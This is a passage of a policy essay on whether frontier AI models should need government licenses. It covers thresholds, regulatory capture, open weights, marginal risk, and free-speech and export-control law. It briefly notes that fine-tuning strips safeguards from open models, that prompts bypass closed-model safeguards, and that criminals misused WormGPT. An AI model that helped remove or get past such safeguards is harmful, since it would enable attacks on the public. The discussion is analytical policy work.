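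The result depends on the threshold the legislature chooses. At the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the same calculation gives a training cost of $14 million, and a $5 million license would add 36 percent. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶ operations and the price of computation fell 30 percent a year, a training run at the threshold would cost about $23 million after five years, and small developers would need licenses again. Legislators could raise the threshold to spare them, but better algorithms would also make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it.

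A revenue threshold is steadier. The draft Great American AI Act uses a figure of $500 million in annual revenue. If a license applied only to companies above that figure, the $5 million would always be less than 1 percent of their revenue. Universities would be exempt, but so would a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and had no product to sell yet.

Either threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, calls this a "regulatory cliff" and argues that developers of open models would be worst off past the threshold, because they would face uncertain liability for what strangers do with their work. A legislature could make the change less abrupt by phasing in duties as developers grow.

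Some evidence suggests that compliance rules favor big companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the EU began enforcing its data protection law, the GDPR, in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of such suppliers by 15 percent for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration in that market rose 17 percent. But most of the change had faded by the end of the year. The GDPR is not a licensing law, and EDRi, which wants it enforced more strictly, evidently thinks its benefits justify some loss of competition.

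### Who would shape the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. A licensing agency for frontier models would be easy to capture. It would need staff who understand such models, and most of those people work for the companies that would apply for licenses. It would also have to decide what counts as a good safety test, and the obvious candidates would be the tests those companies already run.

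Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, and AI Frontiers says OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied for it. Both companies have a commercial reason to fear open competitors. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 percent of the money, according to a Mozilla report cited by Tech Policy Press. By those figures, closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of work, and any rule that removed these cheaper competitors would help protect that income.

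An established company can also benefit from knowing what the government wants, since a newcomer can't prepare for a review if it hasn't seen the terms. The Trump administration had not published the framework for its review of new models by October 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers and who has access to it among the unknowns.

But the largest technology companies don't agree about open models. When the administration was considering limits on open weights in the summer of 2026, Nvidia organized a letter against them. Microsoft (2026) published the text, which says that open models would encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. More than 250 other organizations signed. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did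 not sign at first, and that OpenAI and Google signed within days, after news coverage had focused on their absence. Anthropic said that it also opposed a ban, but Masnick doesn't believe that it does.

Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, so both have a commercial interest in supporting open models, just as Anthropic has one in staying silent. Large technology companies would therefore lobby a licensing agency on both sides of the debate over open models.

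Smaller groups can also win changes. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that safety proposals tend to assume that one company develops a product and controls its distribution. In recent debates in California, open source developers pointed out this mistake in bills, and legislators changed the bills without giving up their safety goals. Slater warns that this took technical and legal expertise, which is scarce among people who write free software.

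Regulatory capture is also a risk with weaker rules. Six chief executives signed the White House accord of September 2026, which required no license. A license is more attractive to capture because it can keep a competitor out of the market, while a disclosure rule can only make the competitor publish more documents.

### Why open weights fit badly with a license

Licenses usually come with continuing duties. An agency can require a licensed company to watch for misuse, suspend a customer, fix a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. A company that keeps its weights private can do all of this, but one that has published them can't do any of it for copies that people have already downloaded.

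*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, explains that anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning takes far less skill and money than building a model, and it can remove the safeguards. Whoever removes them can then share the altered model. A hosting site can take the files down, but people will share them in other ways. For example, the French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could stop the copying.

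People can also run an open model on their own machines, so the developer never sees what they ask it. Privacy advocates have good reason to like this, since a hospital, for example, can use such a model without sending patients' records to another company. But it also hides criminals' requests from anyone who might otherwise have noticed them.

An agency deciding whether to license the release of open weights would therefore have to judge every version that other people might later make, and a cautious official would often refuse. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma conclude in *Untangling AI Openness* that some licensing and certification proposals would in practice prevent the open release of certain frontier models, because no developer could meet the conditions after publication. Their example is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to AI Frontiers, several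 bills in Congress went further and would have made it a crime even to download an unlicensed open model.

Companies don't have perfect control over closed models either. People find prompts that get around the safeguards, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, which can also weaken the safeguards. But the company can respond when it finds out.

Most of the small developers that EFF worries about adapt models published by bigger companies rather than train frontier models themselves. AI Frontiers counted more than 38,000 variants of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen that developers had shared by August 2025. A compute threshold wouldn't protect these developers if licensing prevented the original model's release. A startup with ten employees would never apply for a license, but it could lose the free model its product depends on and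 have to pay for a closed one. This is a stronger version of EFF's objection than the one about compliance costs, because exempting small developers doesn't address it.

### The marginal-risk test

In 2024 the debate over open weights centered on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing sources. An open model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. EFF later raised the same point against special controls on Mythos.

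Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a six-step procedure. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then assesses how much of that harm already happens, what defenses exist, what open models add, and how easily new defenses could deal with that addition. The last step is to state the assumptions behind the answer. When the team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, it found six of the studies incomplete.

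The team tried the procedure on two threats and got different answers. It judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically. Hackers had used other tools for this for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and the team knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. It judged the risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People could already make such pictures with image editing software, but now someone could fine-tune an open model on photos of a particular woman and share it with people who had no skill. The models ran on an ordinary laptop, and nobody could recall them after release.

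In making its low estimate for hacking, the team explicitly assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers, that they would invest in using those tools to update their security, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. The procedure also doesn't compare a model's benefits with its risks, and it can't be used to assess a danger that nobody has thought of.

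### The 2024 federal inquiry

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to study open models. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. One came from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil liberties online. Two people from CDT had also helped write the marginal-risk paper, which has 25 authors, so CDT's support for the test was not independent.

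CDT (2024) warned against regulating open models broadly "based on speculative risks." It expected open models to spread power, speed up innovation and make AI easier to inspect. Because training is so expensive, a few companies tend to dominate the market for closed models, and CDT feared that those companies would decide what knowledge and expression their systems allow. If many employers or lenders relied on the same model, its mistakes could also lead all of them to reject the same person. In CDT's interviews, businesses that build on closed models complained that the developers changed the models or the terms of service too often.

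CDT relied heavily on the history of open source software, which is now in 96 percent of commercial and other code bases. It conceded that openness does not end the concentration of power, since Google gave away a mobile operating system and a browser and became more powerful. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models do not change the fact that only a few companies supply the chips. A year later, CDT's *Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025) still asked the government to promote open AI, but also wanted federal testing standards to cover chemical and biological weapons as well as privacy and discrimination.

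NTIA reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever doing so. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some classes of models later. It wanted officials to track, among other things, how long open models took to match the abilities of closed ones.

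That was a sensible position on the evidence of 2024, but waiting for evidence has a serious drawback. NTIA acknowledged that proof of danger might turn up only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. If the first convincing proof is an attack with an open model, it will be too late to withdraw that model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers now measure the lag NTIA asked about by finding the date when the best closed model first reached an open model's score on a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research group, used an index that combines many tests and put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's new Ergo, an American open model, was 177 days behind.

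These averages cover a wide range of abilities. Lambert (2026) cautions in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as one number hides which abilities open models have matched. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly in photos, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

For licensing, the lag in hacking matters more than the average lag. In August the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If that lag holds, around the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks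 as well as the two OpenAI models that broke into the institute's hardest test network in late 2026. No one will be able to block people who misuse the downloaded model, as OpenAI can with its own customers.

### What people do with open models

Most known misuse of open models is less dramatic. Nobel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool based on an open model, which criminals have used to write malicious software and convincing scam emails. People running fake accounts that supported the Chinese government used faces from an open image generator in their profiles. These cases show that criminals and propagandists find open models useful, but not how much harm the models added, since scam emails and fake accounts are much older than the models. Fake sexual images remain the clearest case of a large marginal risk, and a frontier license would not have prevented them, because the models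 that make them are small and cheap to run.

The 2024 judgment about hacking needs revising. EFF itself told the House in June 2026 that recent advances had "dramatically reduced the skill required to find vulnerabilities." If models now do work that used to require an expert, many more people can attempt an attack. That undermines the assumption that better models would leave the balance between attack and defense roughly unchanged.

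In testimony, Guariglia proposed better defense instead of limits on models. He said intelligence agencies should report the software flaws they find, because criminals with AI will soon find the same ones. He also said agencies should install updates promptly and replace old programs with ones written in languages that prevent common memory errors, which cause at least 65 percent of security flaws. These are good proposals, and they would also help against closed models and human hackers.

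When only closed models can find a certain kind of flaw, their developers can give defenders a head start of about six months before open models catch up. A well-run bank can fix its systems in that time, but a small hospital that updates its software once a year may not, and according to the testimony, some critical systems may be impossible to update at all. Better defense therefore reduces the risk from open models but doesn't remove it, and much of the work will take longer than the head start allows.

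In their June post on export controls, Noble and McSherry asked for rules "no more burdensome than necessary to protect the public." That standard would allow a rule on open weights if the marginal risk became large enough. EFF's 2023 claim that open source AI has "no inherent danger" is harder to defend, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published.

### Is the frontier already concentrated?

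Supporters of licensing reply that a few large companies already control frontier AI, so licensing can't give them control of it. *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that lawmakers should worry less about slowing innovation in a field of a few large companies with steady investment than in one of many startups. Training costs have risen steeply. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models, among the best open models of 2023, would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. The run of 10²⁶ operations in the example above costs more than twenty times as much.

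The reply is convincing about training frontier models. Amazon, which published Ergo, can afford a compliance department, and no hobbyist or tiny startup is about to train Ergo's successor, whether or not a license is required.

Licensing could reduce competition even among large companies. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines, so it could spread despite the shortage. Openness gave a company with too few chips a way to compete with richer ones. If open models could rarely get a license, companies would lose that strategy, and the market could become even more concentrated than it already is.

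The reply also doesn't address the concern of people who adapt open models. They need someone to keep publishing good ones, and the publisher's size matters little to them.

### Review before an irreversible release

Open weights can't be recalled, which is a problem for EFF's position as well as for the licensing agency, because it is also the best reason to examine a model before release. For example, a two-month review might cost the public $100 million a month in lost benefits. If there were a 1 percent chance that the model would let criminals do $50 billion in damage, and the review would catch such a model half the time, it would prevent an expected $250 million in damage at a cost of $200 million.

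0.01 × 0.5 × $50 billion = $250 million

The review saves $250 million on average and costs $200 million, so it is just worth doing. If the model were closed and the company could cut off the attackers early enough to prevent 80 percent of the damage, the review would save only $50 million, less than it costs. These figures are invented, but a review before release is generally worth more when nobody can correct a mistake afterward.

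Review does less good, however, when a model adds little marginal risk. If an equally capable open model is already available, criminals will use that one, and reviewing the new model prevents almost nothing. If a similar model will appear abroad in three months, the review can give defenders at most three more months. A sensible rule would therefore concentrate on the first open model with a dangerous new ability and quickly approve later models with the same ability.

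The government could require review before release without requiring a license. AI Frontiers firmly opposes restricting open models, but accepts that the government could require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with officials and write down why they decided to publish. This would warn defenders without letting an agency block the release. It would not stop a developer from publishing the weights after evaluators found something terrible, which is the case that most worries supporters of licensing. Allowing the government to go to court before the release date would cover that case and leave every other release alone.

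No American rule of either kind would reach the leading open models, which are Chinese. On Raschka's figures, a license requirement in December 2026 could have held back Ergo but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 84 days closer to the frontier. The government could forbid American companies to use Chinese models, but criminals would download them anyway. For now, a license for open weights would mainly restrain the developers who are behind. The case for one will be much stronger if American companies take the lead in open models or China agrees to a similar rule.

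## The objection that licensing restrains speech

The free-speech objection to AI licensing comes from EFF's lawsuit in the 1990s against a US rule that required a license to post certain files on the internet. Developers also publish a model's weights by posting a file. On this view, requiring a license to publish a model is a prior restraint, a government bar on expression before publication, and American courts presume such bars unconstitutional. The presumption isn't absolute, and governments may license some kinds of expression if they follow strict procedures. The strength of the objection depends largely on whether a model is expression at all and on how the license works.

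### The license to publish encryption

Daniel Bernstein wanted to post Snuffle, an encryption program that fills fewer than four printed pages. He had also explained his method in an academic paper and in plain English instructions. The State Department required a license for all three until it conceded, after he sued, that the paper was exempt.

The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) describes the encryption rules after the Commerce Department took them over in 1996. People could print encryption code in a book without a license, but they needed one to post the same text online. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought publication was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests." They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could not go to court.

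In May 1999 two of the three appeals judges held that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can run a computer without conveying information to anyone. The judges answered that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that a computer can't use it until another program translates it into object code. They also rejected the idea that a text loses its protection if it has any practical function. They reasoned that requiring mathematicians to get a license to publish equations would plainly restrain speech, and that cryptographers use source code in much the same way. In a footnote they declined to decide whether object code is speech.

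The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling on September 30, 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. EFF said that it was disappointed but not surprised, and that having to submit code for review before exporting it was still a prior restraint. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 the district judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The same judge's earlier rulings for Bernstein survive, but a district court's rulings don't bind other judges. The withdrawn opinion, the best-known judicial statement that code is speech, is useful for its reasoning but has no force as precedent.

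### Code that expresses and functions

Two appeals court rulings from the following years still stand. One came from a suit by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also told judges to consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing requirement was lawful.

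*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that courts can uphold restrictions on code because of its function, even when they consider it speech. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed with the magazine, which EFF defended, that the program was speech. But it upheld the order against posting the program because the copyright law targeted what the program did to a DVD, regardless of the ideas it conveyed.

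EFF could therefore lose the case even if the court agrees that code is speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) collects later rulings that went the same way. Judges have let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear reactor software, restrict files for printing guns, and make the sellers of a trading program register with a regulator. Mark and Scher work for organizations that want to prevent AI catastrophes, and they were looking for restrictions that would survive in court, so their reading of the law favors licensing. It is still the most detailed analysis of how an AI license would fare in court.

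A license could restrict a model's weights, the text it produces, and the developer's choices in shaping the model, each of which might count as speech.

### Weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. Training algorithms probably are protected speech, because engineers write them in readable programming languages and discuss them in papers and courses. People don't discuss a model's trillion parameters individually. Weights direct a machine, which makes them more like object code than like the Snuffle source code. However, Mark and Scher wrongly say that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, when the judges left that question open.

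The best reply is that people often need a machine to read what is published. A digital photograph, like a file of model weights, is a long list of numbers that people can't interpret unaided, and it is obviously expression. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about companies' use of pharmacy records for marketing, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Researchers also study weights directly, for example to find out how a model stores facts, and they can't do that if nobody may publish the file.

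The comparison with a photograph fails when someone runs the model, because the model produces new text that its developer has never seen and may also carry out tasks. A printing press also makes speech possible without itself being an essay, yet a law requiring a license for every press would raise free-speech problems. EFF makes a similar argument in its June 2026 post on export controls. It concedes that AI models "raise new questions," but argues that freedom of expression requires access to the tools people use to express themselves.

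A court would probably give published weights some protection as speech and then, as in *Corley*, look closely at what the model does. The government would have to justify a license, but that protection would not by itself invalidate it.

### Outputs and the right to read

A licensing agency would test what a model writes. If officials refused a license because the model gave instructions for making a pathogen, they would be judging text.

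The strongest argument for protecting outputs is based on the reader's rights. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the technology policy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) relies on Supreme Court cases about the right to receive information. In one of them, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the addressee's rights. Barthold argues that Americans have the same right to read a language model's output, whether or not a person wrote it.

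Barthold argues that a rule that makes developers cautious also censors their users. An opponent could object that people only have a right to whatever remains after the government has regulated the models. Barthold's answer relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), which arose after Los Angeles punished a bookseller for stocking an obscene book. The Court held that if booksellers had to answer for the contents of every book, they would stock fewer, and the public would lose access to lawful ones.

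The law professor Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that an output is no one's speech. A model has no constitutional rights. Its developer built it to produce almost anything and doesn't know what it will produce next, so the output isn't the developer's message. It isn't the user's either, because she asked for an answer she didn't have, although she is speaking if she later adopts the text and publishes it. Salib doesn't think listeners' rights protect the output, because the propaganda in *Lamont* had human authors, even if they were abroad.

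Neither account works well for everything a model produces. If someone asks a model to turn her complaints about a landlord into a letter to the city council, the letter is her speech in any ordinary sense, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect outputs of this kind. But a model that breaks into a server also does so by producing text, in this case commands, and the First Amendment doesn't protect a human hacker who types the same commands. A license would mostly avoid the dispute over outputs if it tested only whether a model can carry out a break-in, but not if it tested what the model will explain to a curious user.

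Judges have said little about this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, writing that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." Barthold finds that reasoning absurd, and critics of AI companies have emphasized it. But the judge said only that she wasn't prepared to treat the outputs as speech at that stage, and she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

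### The developer's choices

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts but explained that a company makes expressive choices when it selects and ranks other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. Barthold sees the same kind of choice when an AI company picks its training data, decides how the model should behave and sets its guardrails.

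The speech objection would be strong against a license that depended on a model's views. An official who refused to license a model because it was too critical of the president, or too willing to discuss abortion, would be overruling an editorial decision. The objection works badly against a license that depends on whether a model can break into a hospital's network, because the developer may not have intended that ability and is unlikely to regard it as a message.

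The *Moody* majority also left open how to treat feeds that respond only to what users do online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a company is expressing itself if it leaves decisions to an AI system whose judgments no human has made. Barthold thinks looking for a human choice behind each output would be unworkable. A court could avoid that search by protecting the written rules a company gives its model, which people chose, without giving the same protection to every ability the model picked up in training.

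A rule may also harm editorial choices that it doesn't mention. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June 2026 that standards, audits and heavy penalties can together push developers to narrow the range of lawful speech their models produce. A company whose license is at stake may have its model refuse all questions about viruses, including those from students. Cato proposed that the draft Great American AI Act require content-neutral standards and limit any suppression of content to a list of catastrophic harms.

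### How much justification a court would demand

The government needs only a rational reason for a license that doesn't burden speech, and it nearly always has one. If a license does burden speech, how closely courts scrutinize it depends largely on whether the rule targets what someone expresses.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules. The government must show that the rule serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. A requirement to protect a model's weights from theft before release would be a clear example of a content-neutral rule, since it applies regardless of what the model outputs.

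Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules, upholding them only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and most laws fail. A test that fails any model that supplies bioweapon instructions when prompted looks content-based. Mark and Scher accept that regulators will probably need such tests, but think the tests could survive strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups even how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government didn't have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States.

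*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* gives a licensing agency only limited support. The case concerned help given to particular terrorist groups, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently. Someone who posts a model's weights for anyone to download isn't working with a terrorist group, even if one downloads them.

*TikTok v. Garland*, from January 2025, is a better precedent for the government. Congress had ordered the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it shut down in the United States. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law unanimously, deferring to the government's judgment about the danger of China collecting Americans' data. Courts might defer in the same way to a licensing law that Congress justified by the harm models can do to computer networks. But the Court called its decision narrow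 and emphasized that a foreign adversary controlled the app, so the government would have a harder time defending a license requirement for an American laboratory.

Courts apply their hardest test when the government tries to stop a particular publication altogether. In 1971 the Nixon administration failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before a court could block it. In 1979 a judge found that kind of danger and barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

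Mark and Scher expect this test to apply if the government classifies AI research as secret. In 2025 they saw no demonstration of AI's destructive power that would satisfy it. The hacking results of 2026 are much stronger evidence of danger, but still don't show that posting a particular file will surely cause a disaster.

### The safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*

Courts treat licensing somewhat differently from an outright ban, provided that officials can't use it as one. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. In 1965 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set conditions for requiring films to be submitted for review. Any restraint before a court rules must be brief and have a fixed time limit, and a court must be able to decide quickly. The censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and prove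 that the film is unprotected.

The encryption rules failed the first two conditions, so the Ninth Circuit didn't rule on the third. Judges disagree about whether the third always applies. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), three justices thought a city needn't sue when it refuses a license to a sexually oriented business, because an owner whose livelihood depends on the license has a strong reason to sue. An AI company that was refused a license would have at least as strong a reason.

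The Supreme Court relaxed the conditions further in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in a park. The Court held that a content-neutral permit system doesn't need the full *Freedman* procedures. Mark and Scher take this to mean that a neutral AI license wouldn't need procedural safeguards. Their reading goes too far, because the Court still required clear standards and effective review by a judge.

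### A 90-day review of open weights

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring a 90-day government review before anyone publishes the weights of a frontier model. Dunmore, the imaginary developer introduced earlier, applies on June 1. The agency may refuse if it finds the release "contrary to national security," and it may refer a difficult case to the President. Dunmore can ask the agency to reconsider but can't go to court.

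The Ninth Circuit rejected almost the same procedure in 1999. The deadline is August 30, but a referral makes it meaningless. The standard is so vague that nobody could tell whether officials had refused because the model was dangerous or because they disliked Dunmore. If a court decided that publishing weights is speech, it would probably strike down the law.

Even a firm deadline of 90 days could be too long. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago rule that let officials take 50 to 57 days before going to court over a film. Three years later, the Court allowed customs officers 14 days to start a case over imported pictures and courts another 60 to finish it, a total of 74 days. If the agency took its full 90 days and a judge then needed 30, Dunmore would wait 120 days.

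The government could reasonably answer that a censor can watch a film in two hours, while testing a frontier model takes weeks. But the administration's own voluntary program weakens that answer. According to EFF, the program asks companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing 30 days before release, and a judge would want to know why a compulsory review needs three times as long.

Congress could improve the law's chances in court by giving the agency 30 days to decide and letting a judge grant more time if the agency shows that specific tests are unfinished. Dunmore could publish if the agency missed the deadline. To stop the release, the agency would have to sue and prove its case, and the court would also have a deadline to rule. The judge could examine secret evidence in private, but the agency couldn't ask the judge to accept its claims without evidence.

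The standard should name the harms that justify refusing a license and the test results that count as evidence. Unlike "the model is unsafe," a criterion such as "the model breaks into a hardened test network without human help in at least half of its attempts" would let Dunmore prepare for the review and let a judge check the decision. Congress could also limit the review to weights, leaving Dunmore free to publish its papers and training code, which have the best claim to protection.

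Marginal risk would also matter in court, because the government would struggle to justify delaying a model no more capable than those people can already download. Approving such models quickly would make the licensing system easier to defend.

These changes would also make the law less of a license, because a developer who may publish on day 31 unless a judge intervenes hardly needs the agency's permission. The law would resemble the blocking power that Anthropic's draft bill proposed in October 2026, with a compulsory review added before it. People who want a license because they don't trust courts to act in time would lose much of what they want, but they would still get a review before the weights are released and can't be recalled.

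A license to train a model is further from publication and might get more lenient treatment. The Ninth Circuit contrasted the encryption rules with building permits, which any business, including a newspaper, needs to build a new plant. But a frontier license would apply only to AI developers. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because it singled out the press. Whether AI developers deserve similar protection depends on whether their models' outputs are speech, so that dispute would arise even over a training license.

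### The export order of June 2026

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models amounted to a license requirement, which the government imposed without asking Congress for a licensing law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to both models. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality.

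The order was a confidential letter telling one company that it now needed an export license. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied the order to foreigners from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) observed that Commerce might for the first time be treating a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

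This restriction looks worse as a prior restraint than the encryption rules, which at least applied to everyone and gave officials a deadline for acting on an application or passing it to the President. EFF called export controls especially suspect when the government imposes them alone and "without clear and fair standards." Its objection doesn't depend on treating weights as speech, because Americans and users in countries such as Canada and Brazil had lost a tool for writing and research.

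The more immediate legal problem was whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the user receives answers but never the weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that showing object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export either. The government's best argument was that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the order's legal basis plausible but doubted that it covered remote use. The House had passed a bill that January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

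Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, who could no longer use the models its product relied on. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company asked the court to cancel the order. The complaint also argued that the models and their outputs were "informational materials," which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions to protect the exchange of ideas. About a week later the department lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

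That left the rules for the next dangerous model as unclear as before. Rozenshtein concluded that if the federal government wants the power to shut off frontier models, Congress should set standards and a process. This would help the government as much as the companies, because courts are more likely to uphold a power with limits.

### Authority and speed

Congress would have to authorize licensing even if models had no First Amendment protection. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could set up a general license for frontier models. NIST can write voluntary standards but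 can't enforce them. The Defense Production Act lets a president secure supplies for national defense, so it is poorly suited to keeping a model off the market.

A new agency would then have to write its rules. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days, and White House review of the final rule can take another 90.

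90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days

A complicated rule might need 180 days of comment, for a total of 360. Neither total includes time to draft the rule or answer the comments. Open models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by less than 240 days, so an ability that prompted a new rule could be freely available before the rule took effect.

Congress can shorten the process by exempting the agency from White House review or setting a deadline, and the agency could skip public comment in an emergency. But judges applying free-speech law want standards that are specific and hard for officials to manipulate, while safety experts want to change the tests as models improve. A statute could meet both needs by fixing the list of harms and letting the agency update the tests for them, as long as it publishes each test before applying it.

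### Which groups have made the argument

EFF applied the free-speech argument directly to government control over the release of models when it objected to the export order. In House testimony that month, it also opposed requiring permission for new models more generally. EFF therefore objects to more than one badly written letter, but its concession about cybersecurity risks leaves room for a narrow law. It made similar room in the Clearview case, where it defended a privacy law despite the speech at stake.

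The ACLU supported Bernstein in a joint brief with CDT, EPIC, Human Rights Watch and others. The brief concerned encryption software and doesn't commit any of them to a view on licensing frontier models. If the ACLU applied the distinction between speech and conduct that it drew in the Clearview case, it could oppose censorship of what models write and still accept government regulation of some of what they do.

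Cato has described AI tools as speech and criticized the export order on that ground. In its paper on outputs, TechFreedom attacks proposals to keep minors away from companion chatbots and to stop models from giving professional advice. These proposals would restrict how models are used, not require a license to build or release one.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) issued a statement at the start of the 2025 legislative sessions objecting to mandatory labels on AI-generated content, restrictions on political deepfakes, and a Texas bill that would have made developers liable for algorithmic discrimination and required them to publish regular risk reports. Those are objections to liability and compelled speech, and the statement didn't address licensing. But its reasoning could hinder people who prefer disclosure to licensing, because a court that accepted FIRE's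 view of risk reports might also limit what a transparency law can require frontier developers to publish.

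## The objection that licensing gives the state a tool of surveillance and retaliation

A licensing law could survive every court challenge and still be dangerous if officials used it to punish companies they disliked. Developers would need permission for each new model, so they would always have a reason to please those officials. The agency would also have to collect information about people who rent computers to find out who is training models. EFF raised the problem of records and shutdown powers in 2024. The Trump administration's actions in 2026 provided considerable evidence about retaliation, though they did not involve a licensing law.

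### What enforcement requires

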